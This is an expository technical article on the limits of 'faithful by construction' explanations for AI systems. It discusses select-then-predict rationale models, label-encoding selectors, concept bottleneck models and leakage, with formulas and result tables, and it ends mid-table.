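# The limits of faithful-by-construction arguments for explaining AI systems

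## What does it mean to call an explanation faithful by construction?

Researchers call an explanation of an AI system faithful when it correctly represents how the system reached its output, whether or not anyone finds it convincing. Faithfulness is hard to test because the workings of modern AI systems are hard to read. Some builders therefore design the system so that the explanation is part of the computation that produces the output, and conclude that it needs no separate test. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) used the phrase "faithful by construction" for a text classifier that receives only a selected snippet of its input, and builders of quite different systems now reason in the same way.

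Whether an explanation is faithful can matter legally. A US lender that turns down an applicant must give the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of the rule, quoted in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), those reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". When a machine-learning model does the scoring, meeting this requirement involves finding out which factors the model used.

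### Networks, transformers and interventions

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule the network ends up following. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know every weight and can compute the output for any input, but still cannot tell which variables matter or why the network works on cases outside its training examples.

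Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (*PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a Llama model that needs four tokens for "Colosseum"), and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then refines the vector at each position. Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and the MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, processes each position separately through a nonlinear function. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling along the way, the total after $L$ layers is

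$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are what the attention and the MLP of layer $l$ added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats this sum as central to the study of model internals, since it lets a researcher break the computation into separate contributions. At the end, the model multiplies the final vector $h$ by a stored vector $W_y$ for each possible next token $y$. The result, $h \cdot W_y$, is that token's logit, a score that the model then converts into a probability.

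Inspecting these internal values shows what information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Probes, for example, are small classifiers that researchers train to read a property off a model's vectors. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Guide Labs, points out that a probe can be perfectly accurate even when the model ignores that property. To learn what the model uses, researchers intervene by changing an internal value, letting the rest of the computation run, and seeing what happens to the output.

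### Faithful, plausible, accurate

Much of the later discussion starts from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). The paper separates faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

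Several natural ways of checking faithfulness measure plausibility instead. People asked to rate an explanation can't tell whether it matches the model unless they already understand the model. Comparing the explanation with ones that humans wrote also fails, since a model may reach its answer by a route no human would take. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject testing whether explanations help users make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the more plausible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the model works.

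A faithful explanation of a model can still be wrong about the world. If the model reasons badly, a faithful explanation describes that bad reasoning. The explanation can be wrong about the world even when the model never errs. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes two models that both track a phenomenon perfectly, one through a structure like the phenomenon's own and the other through a different structure. A faithful account of the second model would misdescribe the phenomenon.

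Matching outputs are therefore weak evidence of matching steps, whether we compare two models or a model and the world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accordingly distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from a stricter kind they call explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate values that the explanation predicts for each layer also closely match the model's own over some range of inputs. "Mechanistic faithfulness" is a less confusing name for the stricter kind, because Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) use "explanatory" differently in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. They call a written explanation causally faithful if the model's answer depends on it, and explanatorily faithful if it describes how the model decided. An answer can depend on a text that misdescribes the decision, so a design that forces the answer to depend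 on the text guarantees only causal faithfulness.

The requirement itself is also somewhat vague. Suppose a bank rejects an applicant who has too much debt and a recent default, either of which would have been enough for denial. A notice that names only the debt gives a sufficient reason, but the bank would still have said no without the debt. Whether the notice is faithful depends on whether "reason" means "enough to produce the result" or "the result would change without it". Shanklin and colleagues prove that standard tests for these two readings can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They hold that the explanation's purpose must determine which reading applies. That seems right, so a guarantee of faithfulness is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation asserts.

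### The case for models that explain themselves

The best-known argument for building faithfulness in comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. She objects to training a black box, meaning a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or whose owner keeps it secret, and then building a second model to explain it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes, "Explanations must be wrong." Her reasoning is that if the second model matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. Any less perfect match leaves some cases explained wrongly. If the two models agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong 10% of the time, and a person facing a parole decision has no way to know whether their case is in that 10%. For such decisions, Rudin wants a model simple enough to be its own explanation.

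This advice is useful only if simple models perform well, and Rudin has a good example of one that does. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions, and it takes more than 130 inputs. An algorithm called CORELS found three rules that do about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else.

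The dilemma applies more strongly to explanations that aim to reproduce a whole model than to partial ones, which can be exactly right about the cases they cover. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) reports partial rules that produced no false positives against the true model on three credit datasets. Rudin's strongest evidence comes from tables of data whose columns already mean something, and language models are a harder case. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) considers Rudin's proposal for language models, but reports that more interpretable models often perform worse and that making up the loss would take models of impractical size. The Guide Labs team disagrees, reporting that in its experiments building in readable concepts reduced performance only slightly and the loss did not grow with scale.

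Jacovi and Goldberg have a different objection. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that someone must verify with the same tests that apply to any other explanation. They had in mind the recent case of attention weights, which many researchers had treated as a built-in explanation of which words mattered until others found good reasons to doubt it.

In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) explain why attention weights can mislead as explanations. In older attention models, the weights specify exactly how much each intermediate vector contributes to a sum. But an opaque network produced those vectors and may already have mixed information from several words into each one, so a heavy weight at the seventh position need not mean that the seventh word mattered. Madsen and colleagues find that much of what they call the intrinsic approach,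 which builds the explanation into the model, likewise makes only part of the model readable.

They are just as critical of the post-hoc approach, which explains a model after training. They describe its history as a cycle in which new methods are proposed and then debunked. For instance, some probes found grammatical properties as well in untrained networks as in trained ones. They add that, without any guarantee, it is impossible to know when a faithful post-hoc method has been found. They praise people who choose an intrinsically explainable model, provided those people also measure its faithfulness.

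Rudin and the critics disagree less than they seem to. The three-rule list easily meets Jacovi and Goldberg's demand, because there is nothing else in the model to check. The attention models failed because most of the model was outside the attention weights.

### The argument and its gaps

Call the AI system whose behaviour needs explaining the original model. A stand-in model is a second, more readable model that people explain in its place; the literature also says "surrogate" or "replacement model". The faithful-by-construction argument then runs:

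1. The explanation is an exact reading of the computation of some model S.
2. S is the original model, or equals it in the relevant respects.
3. Therefore the explanation is faithful to the original model.

Builders can often prove that the reading is exact with a few lines of algebra. The algebra doesn't support the claim that S matches the original, which is a factual claim about two systems. Even when both claims hold, the reading may cover only a small part of the computation or mislabel what it covers. The argument can therefore fail in four places, and a loan office example can show each of them.

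**The substitution gap** is the difference between the stand-in, which the guarantee covers, and the original model. Suppose a bank's large model turns down an application, and the staff explain the denial using a ten-line scorecard they fitted to the model's past decisions. The reasons they give are exactly true of the scorecard, but the large model made the decision.

Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to it, found that the linear model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But COMPAS appears not to be linear, and it may well make no use of race beyond what age and criminal history already carry. In that case, the linear model put weight on race to compensate for assuming a linear relationship. Even if the two models' outputs had matched, that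 would not have shown that COMPAS depended on race. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines the use of open language models to explain closed ones, finds that two models can make matching predictions while assigning importance to different parts of the input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) likens a replacement model to a laboratory organism that biologists study in place of another. The comparison is fair, and it implies that researchers need to show that findings about a replacement model carry over to the original, as biologists expect to do for results in mice.

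The **scope gap** is the difference between the inputs on which a match holds and those on which people use the explanation. Suppose the bank compares its scorecard with the large model on last year's applicants and finds 95% agreement. If one applicant in twenty is self-employed, the scorecard could disagree with the model on all of them and agree on everyone else. A self-employed applicant who asks for reasons therefore can't rely on the average. Most stand-ins carry this risk because their builders require agreement only on a finite set of cases, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be strictly faithful everywhere. They would rather have researchers state how faithful a method is for a given task or region of inputs, which would at least make its limits explicit.

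An explanation has a **coverage gap** when everything in it is true but too much is missing. A bank that writes "we considered your income" tells the applicant that income entered the calculation, but not how the calculation used it. Rudin gives an example from image recognition, where a saliency map marks the parts of a picture that bear on the output. For one photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map of the evidence for "transverse flute". Both maps might show the location of the evidence correctly, but neither helps anyone understand why the model would choose the dog over the flute.

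**The labelling gap** is the difference between the information a part of the model carries and what its name describes. The bank's model might have a factor called "credit history" that, through some quirk of the data, also tracks the applicant's neighbourhood. The bank could then calculate the factor's contribution exactly and still mislead the applicant about the reason for its decision. The equivalent in the Guide Labs paper is an internal variable named "sports" that also holds information about gender. The numbers correctly predict what happens when someone changes the variable, even though its name is incomplete.

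Whole components can have misleading names too. Neural module networks answer a question by assembling a small program from parts with names such as "find" and "filter". The program is an exact record of which parts ran and in what order. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses cases where a part does not do what its name suggests, so a reader of the program misunderstands the computation. Shanklin and colleagues point out that Congress wanted denial notices in lending to discourage discrimination. An innocuous name for a factor that carries a protected characteristic could defeat that purpose by hiding the discrimination.

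### When the argument is sound

Sometimes all four gaps close. If a court really did use the three CORELS rules, and nothing else, to predict arrests, then the rules would be a faithful explanation of every prediction. The court would be explaining the model it used. The rules apply to every defendant, they are the whole of the computation, and "age" means age. (Even here "prior offences" has to mean offences on record.)

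When an explanation uses a separate stand-in for the model, the builder has to prove that the two match, which is possible for some kinds of model. The same survey of combinatorial methods describes stand-ins $g$ that must satisfy $g(x) = h(x)$ for every input $x$ in the domain, where $h$ is the original model. One algorithm takes an ensemble of decision trees, which reach a prediction jointly, and finds a minimal single tree with identical outputs. The search is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in the worst case. The resulting tree closes the scope gap for outputs, but it may still reach them by different steps than the ensemble does.

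An easier way to make an explanation faithful by construction is to have it claim less. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) reserves the term "inherently faithful" for tools whose central claim can be checked by running the original model. For example, to find out whether a loan applicant would have been approved with $1,000 less debt, such a tool edits the application, runs the bank's own model on it rather than an approximation of that model, and reports the decision. The result is certain for that edited application, but it doesn't show how the model weighs debt in general.

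For large language models, the Guide Labs team gives the most explicit list of what a sound argument needs. The variables in the explanation must be part of the computation that produces the output. The explanation must predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out: if $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in the logit of token $y$ and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change that the explanation implies, then

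$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi$$

for some stated tolerance $\xi$. The interventions must be of a kind that training prepared the model for, since otherwise the test records how the model behaves on inputs unlike any it has met. The human-readable names must be accurate. And the named variables must account for at least a stated share of the prediction, with the remainder on display.

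The team calls the result a targeted guarantee for specified questions and says it does not account for every neuron. A suitable architecture can guarantee that the variables are part of the computation and reduce $\xi$ to zero. The accuracy of the names and the size of the remainder depend on what the model learns in training, so the builders have to measure both on the trained model.

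## If a model sees only a selected excerpt, is the excerpt its reason?

A select-then-predict model classifies a text in two steps. A selector reads the whole text and picks out some of its words, and a predictor then classifies the text from those words alone. The builders present the chosen words, often called a rationale or a highlight, as the explanation. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced the design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. If $x$ is the text and the selector $s$ outputs a one or a zero for each word, the prediction is

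$$\hat{y} = p(s(x) \odot x)$$

where $\odot$ blanks out every word that got a zero and $p$ is the predictor.

The selector is not given labels for which words to pick. In the original design, both networks train together on the correct labels for the texts, with a penalty for long or scattered excerpts. Because each word is either selected or not, training has to average results over random selections, which makes it unstable. When Jain and colleagues reran this design with different random seeds on SST, a set of short sentences labeled positive or negative, one variant's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) ranged from 0.49 to 0.83.

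Their own pipeline, FRESH, avoids joint training:

1. A first model learns the task from full texts and yields an importance score for each word, for example from its attention weights.
2. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous passage, up to a fixed length.
3. A new classifier learns the task from the excerpts alone.

The importance scores can be unfaithful to the first model without harming the argument, because the claim of faithfulness concerns only the final classifier. Jain and colleagues tested the pipeline on five datasets. These are the average F1 scores for the best variant of each method:

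| Task | Text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST: sentiment of a sentence | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| AGNews: topic of a news item | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference: result of a medical trial | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Movies: sentiment of a long review | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC: whether an answer about a passage is true | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

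FRESH loses little performance except on SST, where an excerpt containing a fifth of an average sentence is about three words long. Human readers who saw only a continuous FRESH excerpt from each of 100 film reviews identified the sentiment 92% of the time, compared with 84% for random passages and 99% for passages that people had chosen. On MultiRC, the advantage over random passages was smaller, 69% against 65%.

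### What the guarantee leaves out

However complicated the predictor is, it is guaranteed to use only the excerpt, because the other words never reach it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say why the selector chose a particular excerpt or how the predictor uses it. Leaving the selector's choice unexplained is a serious omission, since the selector read the entire text. This is a coverage gap, in the terms of the previous section.

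Recent papers still describe the guarantee too broadly. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) says that restricting the classifier to the rationale ensures that the selected words were responsible for the classification. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) credit the design with a "certification of exclusion", meaning that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. This holds only for the predictor, not the whole system, because $x$ in the formula above is also the selector's input. A word that the selector blanks out can still affect which words it keeps.

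To see how bad this can get, suppose the selector has learned to classify film reviews by itself. It passes on a comma when a review is positive and a full stop when it is negative:

- "The plot drags, and the lead looks bored." The selector classifies this as negative and passes on only the full stop. The predictor outputs "negative".
- "The plot races, and the lead looks thrilled." The selector classifies this as positive and passes on only the comma. The predictor outputs "positive".

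The predictor used one punctuation mark each time, exactly as guaranteed. But both reviews contain both marks, so the punctuation reveals nothing about either film. The words that made the difference are missing from the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, and point out that a selector could equally well use the position of the excerpt or the number of capital letters as its code. (Concept models have a related problem, leakage, when a named unit carries more than its name says.)

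Nothing in the training objective discourages such a code. The predictions are correct and the excerpt could hardly be shorter.

### Trained selectors that encode the label

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that training the selector and predictor jointly can favour selections that encode the label. The best solution selects at most one feature per input if the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than input features, and training penalises each extra selected feature.

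They used L2X, an existing method that trains a selector and a predictor together, to demonstrate the problem. The task was to recognise handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels, and the selector could pass on only one pixel. The predictor was still right 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a model that saw the whole image. The pixel's location can distinguish ten digits even though its brightness can't. Choosing one pixel out of 784 can convey up to $\log_2 784 \approx 9.6$ bits, and naming a digit takes only about 3.3.

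To detect codes, Jethani and colleagues proposed a score called EVAL-X. They train a separate evaluator on images with pixels removed at random, so that the choice of pixels carries no information about the digit. Then they test it on the selector's excerpts. Because the evaluator has not learned the code, it can predict the digit only from what the pixels show. With L2X's single pixels, its accuracy was 11.4%, about chance. On chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under the same test. About half the hearts in that dataset were enlarged, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

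Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor itself on random selections, then trains the selector to find inputs that help the predictor. On the digits, REAL-X scored 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with the independent evaluator. Two radiologists ranked the highlights from four methods on 50 X-rays and put REAL-X first almost every time.

A one-pixel limit strongly encourages a code, so this result shows what can happen more than what usually happens. The evidence for ordinary text is weaker. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier to predict a model's decision from the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. On IMDB film reviews, it was right 69% of the time for the Lei design and 54% for FRESH, where chance is 50%. The lower figure for FRESH makes sense because nothing in FRESH rewards the extractor for helping the final classifier. On Evidence Inference,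 though, the positions revealed more about FRESH's decisions than about the Lei model's. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such results show that a signal is available, but not whether the predictor uses it.

Liu and colleagues found a case much like the comma example, in which a selector trained jointly with a predictor on beer reviews selected only a full stop from a positive review. They call the example cherry-picked, but they also ran a broader test. They trained a selector with no reward for accuracy, so that it kept an arbitrary 10% of each review, and then trained a predictor on these excerpts. It reached about 95% accuracy. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% on the same excerpts, so they contained little sentiment. The 95% accuracy did not carry over well to new reviews, which suggests memorisation more than a working code. Still, if a predictor learns meaningless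 patterns this easily, joint training rewards the selector for supplying more of them.

### Codes made of sensible words

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a case that is worse than an excerpt containing only a full stop, because the excerpt would not make a reader suspicious. The selector has learned to choose the kind of words that people highlight. A reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. In the training data, "Iran" happens to correlate with negative reviews. The selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes on "disappointed", and the predictor outputs "negative". A reader would think that the model had misjudged an ambiguous word, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have reversed the prediction.

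A selector can also leave out a word or measurement that determines which other inputs matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the patient's risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be. A selector can read the troponin value and pass on only the appropriate image, so no explanation includes troponin even though it affects every prediction.

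Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers all these cases. Let $x_v$ be the part of the input at positions $v$, let $a$ be its content, and let $E_v = 1$ when the selector chooses exactly those positions. The explanation encodes the label $y$ if, for some excerpts that actually occur,

$$q(y \mid x_v = a, E_v = 1) \neq q(y \mid x_v = a)$$

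where $q$ is the probability in the data. In other words, the fact that the selector chose these words is informative about the label beyond what the words themselves convey. That a review contains a comma is no guide to its sentiment, but in the example above, the fact that the selector chose the comma settles it.

Puli and colleagues use this definition to improve on EVAL-X. They prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But short excerpts often can't reach that score, and below it EVAL-X can rank an encoding explanation above a non-encoding one. They demonstrated this with images made of four patches, where the colour on the left determined which of two animal photos on the right set the label. A selector that showed the relevant photo and hid the colour scored −0.41, higher than the −0.61 scored by a selector that always showed the same photo and so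 could not encode anything.

Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the extra information that the choice conveys. The penalty lowered the encoding selector's score to −0.87 and left the non-encoding selector's at −0.61. In this task, any score below −0.69, the score for guessing at even odds, indicates encoding. STRIPE-X also detected encoding in REAL-X, which left out the colour on every image when Puli and colleagues limited it to one patch. In the earlier experiments by Jethani and colleagues, REAL-X could select several features and always included the one that determined which others mattered. Training on random selections therefore prevents crude encoding, but not encoding that arises when the excerpt is too short to hold everything relevant. STRIPE-X also relies on trained models to estimate the probabilities, and poor estimates can produce wrong results.

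### What readers infer from a highlight

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people naturally read a highlight in one of two ways. They may take it as a summary, assuming that the model condensed the text to everything that mattered and then decided from that version. Or they may take it as evidence, assuming that the model decided first and then picked out words that support the decision. Select-then-predict doesn't guarantee that either reading is correct. The selector may have determined the decision before choosing any words, so the excerpt may not summarize what mattered. The excerpt also need not support a decision the model made from the full text.

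Whether the excerpt is the model's reason matters to anyone who wants to challenge a decision. In one example, a model classifies a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive and highlights only the word "nice". The highlight suggests that the product's sturdiness didn't count, but the selector also processed that part of the review, so sturdiness could have affected the classification.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order of selection and prediction. In their predict-select-verify design, the predictor first decides from the full text. A selector then looks for an excerpt from which the same predictor reaches the same decision. This does not reduce accuracy, and the excerpt is certain to support the decision, but they do not claim that it contains all the evidence. In the Iran case, "disappointed" might well pass the check even though the original prediction was based on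 "Iran". The reader would learn only that "disappointed" was sufficient by itself, but most readers would assume more.

### Repairs, and current language models

Another repair adds a second predictor that receives only the words left out. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes how, in 2019, Yu and colleagues trained the selector to make this second predictor fail. The method should catch the comma code, because "drags" and "bored" would be among the words left out. It is less likely to catch a hidden troponin value. Puli and colleagues prove that scores based on the omitted input can give the best score to such an explanation. In their animal images, the colour and the other photo reveal nothing about the label once the relevant photo is removed.

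Liu and colleagues instead train an attacker, a third network that searches each text for an excerpt that makes the predictor choose the wrong label. If the predictor treats a comma as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can find a comma in a negative one. The predictor then learns to treat such excerpts as uninformative. Attacks succeeded very often against the standard design. After this training, they succeeded about half the time, which is the level of chance. The selected words also overlapped more with the words people had marked, but this overlap measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The models trained this way were small by current standards, and Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, served only as a comparison.

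*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to small Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. One procedure, Merlin, masks parts of a document to help the model reach the right answer, and another, Morgana, masks parts to mislead it. The model is not told which procedure produced its text, and it learns to answer correctly or decline. On texts masked by Morgana, the trained models' rate of wrong answers was 25 to 60 percentage points lower than the original models'.

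The method also gives a numerical guarantee. If $\epsilon_c$ is the model's error rate on Merlin's texts and $\epsilon_s$ is the rate at which Morgana fools it, then the precision of Merlin's selections, meaning how reliably they indicate the right answer, is at least roughly

$$1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{\epsilon_s}{1 - \epsilon_c + \epsilon_s}$$

With both error rates at 10%, the bound is 0.8. On a balanced yes-or-no question, that guarantees only 0.28 bits of information out of a possible 1. The guarantee also depends on how well Morgana finds misleading selections. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) states the ideal result for an optimal adversary, but finding the most misleading selection requires trying exponentially many. Deiseroth and colleagues test words or sentences one at a time and mask the highest-scoring ones, so the true $\epsilon_s$ may be higher than they measure. The bound also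 concerns what the excerpt reveals about the correct answer, which may differ from the model's reason for giving it.

Researchers also ask language models to quote the evidence for their answers, as *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) does with GPT-4 and Gemini. This method lacks even the select-then-predict guarantee, because the model has the full text when it answers. Puli and colleagues tested the practice on Llama 3 with artificial reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." A second sentence either confirmed this or told the reader to swap the two adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment towards the film and for every word it had used to decide. In more than 70% of cases, it quoted the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that showed which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78,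 far below the −0.69 threshold. Running a second model on the quoted word alone would restore the guarantee about the predictor. But given only "hollow", that model would probably answer "negative", and the explanation would still omit the sentence about swapping.

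## If every prediction passes through named concepts, do the concepts explain it?

A concept bottleneck model explains its predictions with named properties of the input instead of excerpts from it. To identify a bird in a photograph, for example, it first scores properties such as "black wings" and "medium-sized", then predicts the species from those scores alone. Researchers had tried similar models by 2009, but most current work follows a 2020 paper by Koh and colleagues.

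Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe the design as two functions. An encoder $g$ turns the input $x$ into a list of concept scores, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and a head $f$ computes the prediction from the scores, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. The training data needs labels for the concepts, $c$, as well as for the final answer, $y$. If both parts train together, they minimise

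$$\lambda\, L_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y)$$

where $L_c$ penalises wrong concept scores, $L_y$ penalises wrong answers, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. With $\lambda = 0$ the result is an ordinary network whose middle layer has no particular meaning.

In a soft model, the encoder and the head train together, and each score is a probability between 0 and 1. Some variants instead use logits, which have no upper or lower limit. In a hard model, they train separately on the true concept labels, and the model rounds each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the head.

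A user who spots a wrong concept can correct its value, and the head then recomputes the prediction. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs. Such corrections also help test whether the head uses each score the way its name suggests. If it does, correcting the concepts should improve the predictions.

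The design guarantees that the head uses only the scores, but the named concepts fully explain a prediction only if the scores carry no information beyond those concepts.

### How a score can carry something else

Suppose a bank's model has a concept called "stable income". Two applicants both have stable incomes, but the encoder gives 0.80 to the one from the north of the city and 0.81 to the one from the south. The head computes the logit for approval as

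$$1000 \times \text{score} - 805$$

The northern applicant scores −5, a 0.7% probability of approval, and the southern applicant scores +5, or 99.3%. Both would read that the model rated their income as stable, although the difference in their scores came from their neighbourhoods.

This is leakage, and training does little to prevent it. Both scores are on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is unaffected. With the usual loss, $-\ln(\text{score})$ when the concept is present, the penalties are nearly equal, at 0.223 and 0.211. A weight of 1,000 is exaggerated, but a model could use smaller weights by spreading the same information over many concepts.

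Leakage also undermines corrections. If a loan officer checks the northern applicant's income, finds it stable and sets the score to 1, the logit jumps to 195 and the model approves the loan. The officer only confirmed what the model had already predicted, but the new score overwrote the information about the neighbourhood, which led to the approval.

Parisini and colleagues describe a medical case in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. The model can improve its recommendations by encoding signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade would also change the information about spread, with no way of knowing it.

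### Measuring leakage

Two papers from April 2025 measure leakage using mutual information. $I(a; b)$ is the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$, and $H(b)$ is the uncertainty to begin with. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

One way to estimate leakage is to train two classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true concepts alone and the other from the true concepts plus the model's scores. If the second predicts better, the scores contain information beyond the concepts. On artificial data with known amounts of leakage, the estimates generally rose and fell with the true amount. A few were negative, which is impossible for a real amount of information, so small estimates deserve caution.

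Parisini and colleagues instead give each concept its own score:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

This measures how much more information about the answer the model's version of concept $i$ contains than the true concept does. A companion measure covers extra information about other concepts. The first measure shows which concepts are risky to correct, but it could miss leakage in a unit that also represents its own concept badly, because the leaked information offsets the lost information in the subtraction. The measure from Makonnen and colleagues avoids this by holding the true concepts fixed.

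Ordinary accuracy can miss leakage entirely. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with almost identical accuracy on three artificial datasets. They then gave each model's head the true concepts and compared its accuracy with that of a head trained on true concepts from the start:

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Shortfall when given true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
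| TabularToy | soft, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| TabularToy | logit, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| dSprites | logit, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| dSprites | logit, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes | soft, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 3dshapes | soft, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

The model in the last row got every concept and every answer right, yet its head could not do the task from the concepts themselves. Parisini and colleagues picked these pairs to illustrate the problem, so the table is better evidence of how bad leakage can be than of its usual severity. Across eight datasets, including photographs of birds and of skin lesions, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

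Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and very high values interfered with learning the task. Removing some of the relevant concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear head, the easiest kind to read, on a nonlinear task increased it in 7 of 9. Simplifying the readable part of the model can therefore push complexity into the scores, where it is hard to see.

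Hard models, which round their concept scores, are better at preventing leakage. Parisini and colleagues treat them as free of leakage by definition, whereas Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that even rounded scores leak a little. Both could be right, depending on how the head is trained. A head trained on true concept labels learns to use only the concepts, but one trained on the encoder's rounded predictions can also use patterns in the encoder's errors.

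Concept embedding models, at the other extreme, represent each concept with a vector instead of one number. Removing up to 90% of the annotated concepts left these models' accuracy on the bird photographs essentially unchanged, so the predicted species depended mostly on something other than the named concepts.

### The missing bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training loss. The loss rewards each unit for predicting its concept but does not penalize it for encoding other information. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire input and still satisfy the loss.

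The proposed remedy adds a penalty for information beyond the concept. In practice, the penalty is the squared distance between a unit's value and a fixed target. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, so everyone with a stable income should get the same score. The encoder also adds random noise to each value, which would hide a difference as small as the one between 0.80 and 0.81.

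To test this, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some relevant properties from the concept list and measured how much information the units carried about them. In the table, "leaked" is the share of uncertainty about these properties that the units remove, beyond what the true concepts reveal. The table shows results for the remedy at its strictest setting.

| Task | Leaked, standard | Leaked, with remedy | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, with remedy |
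|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D: shape of an object | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D: shape of an object | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10: type of object | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
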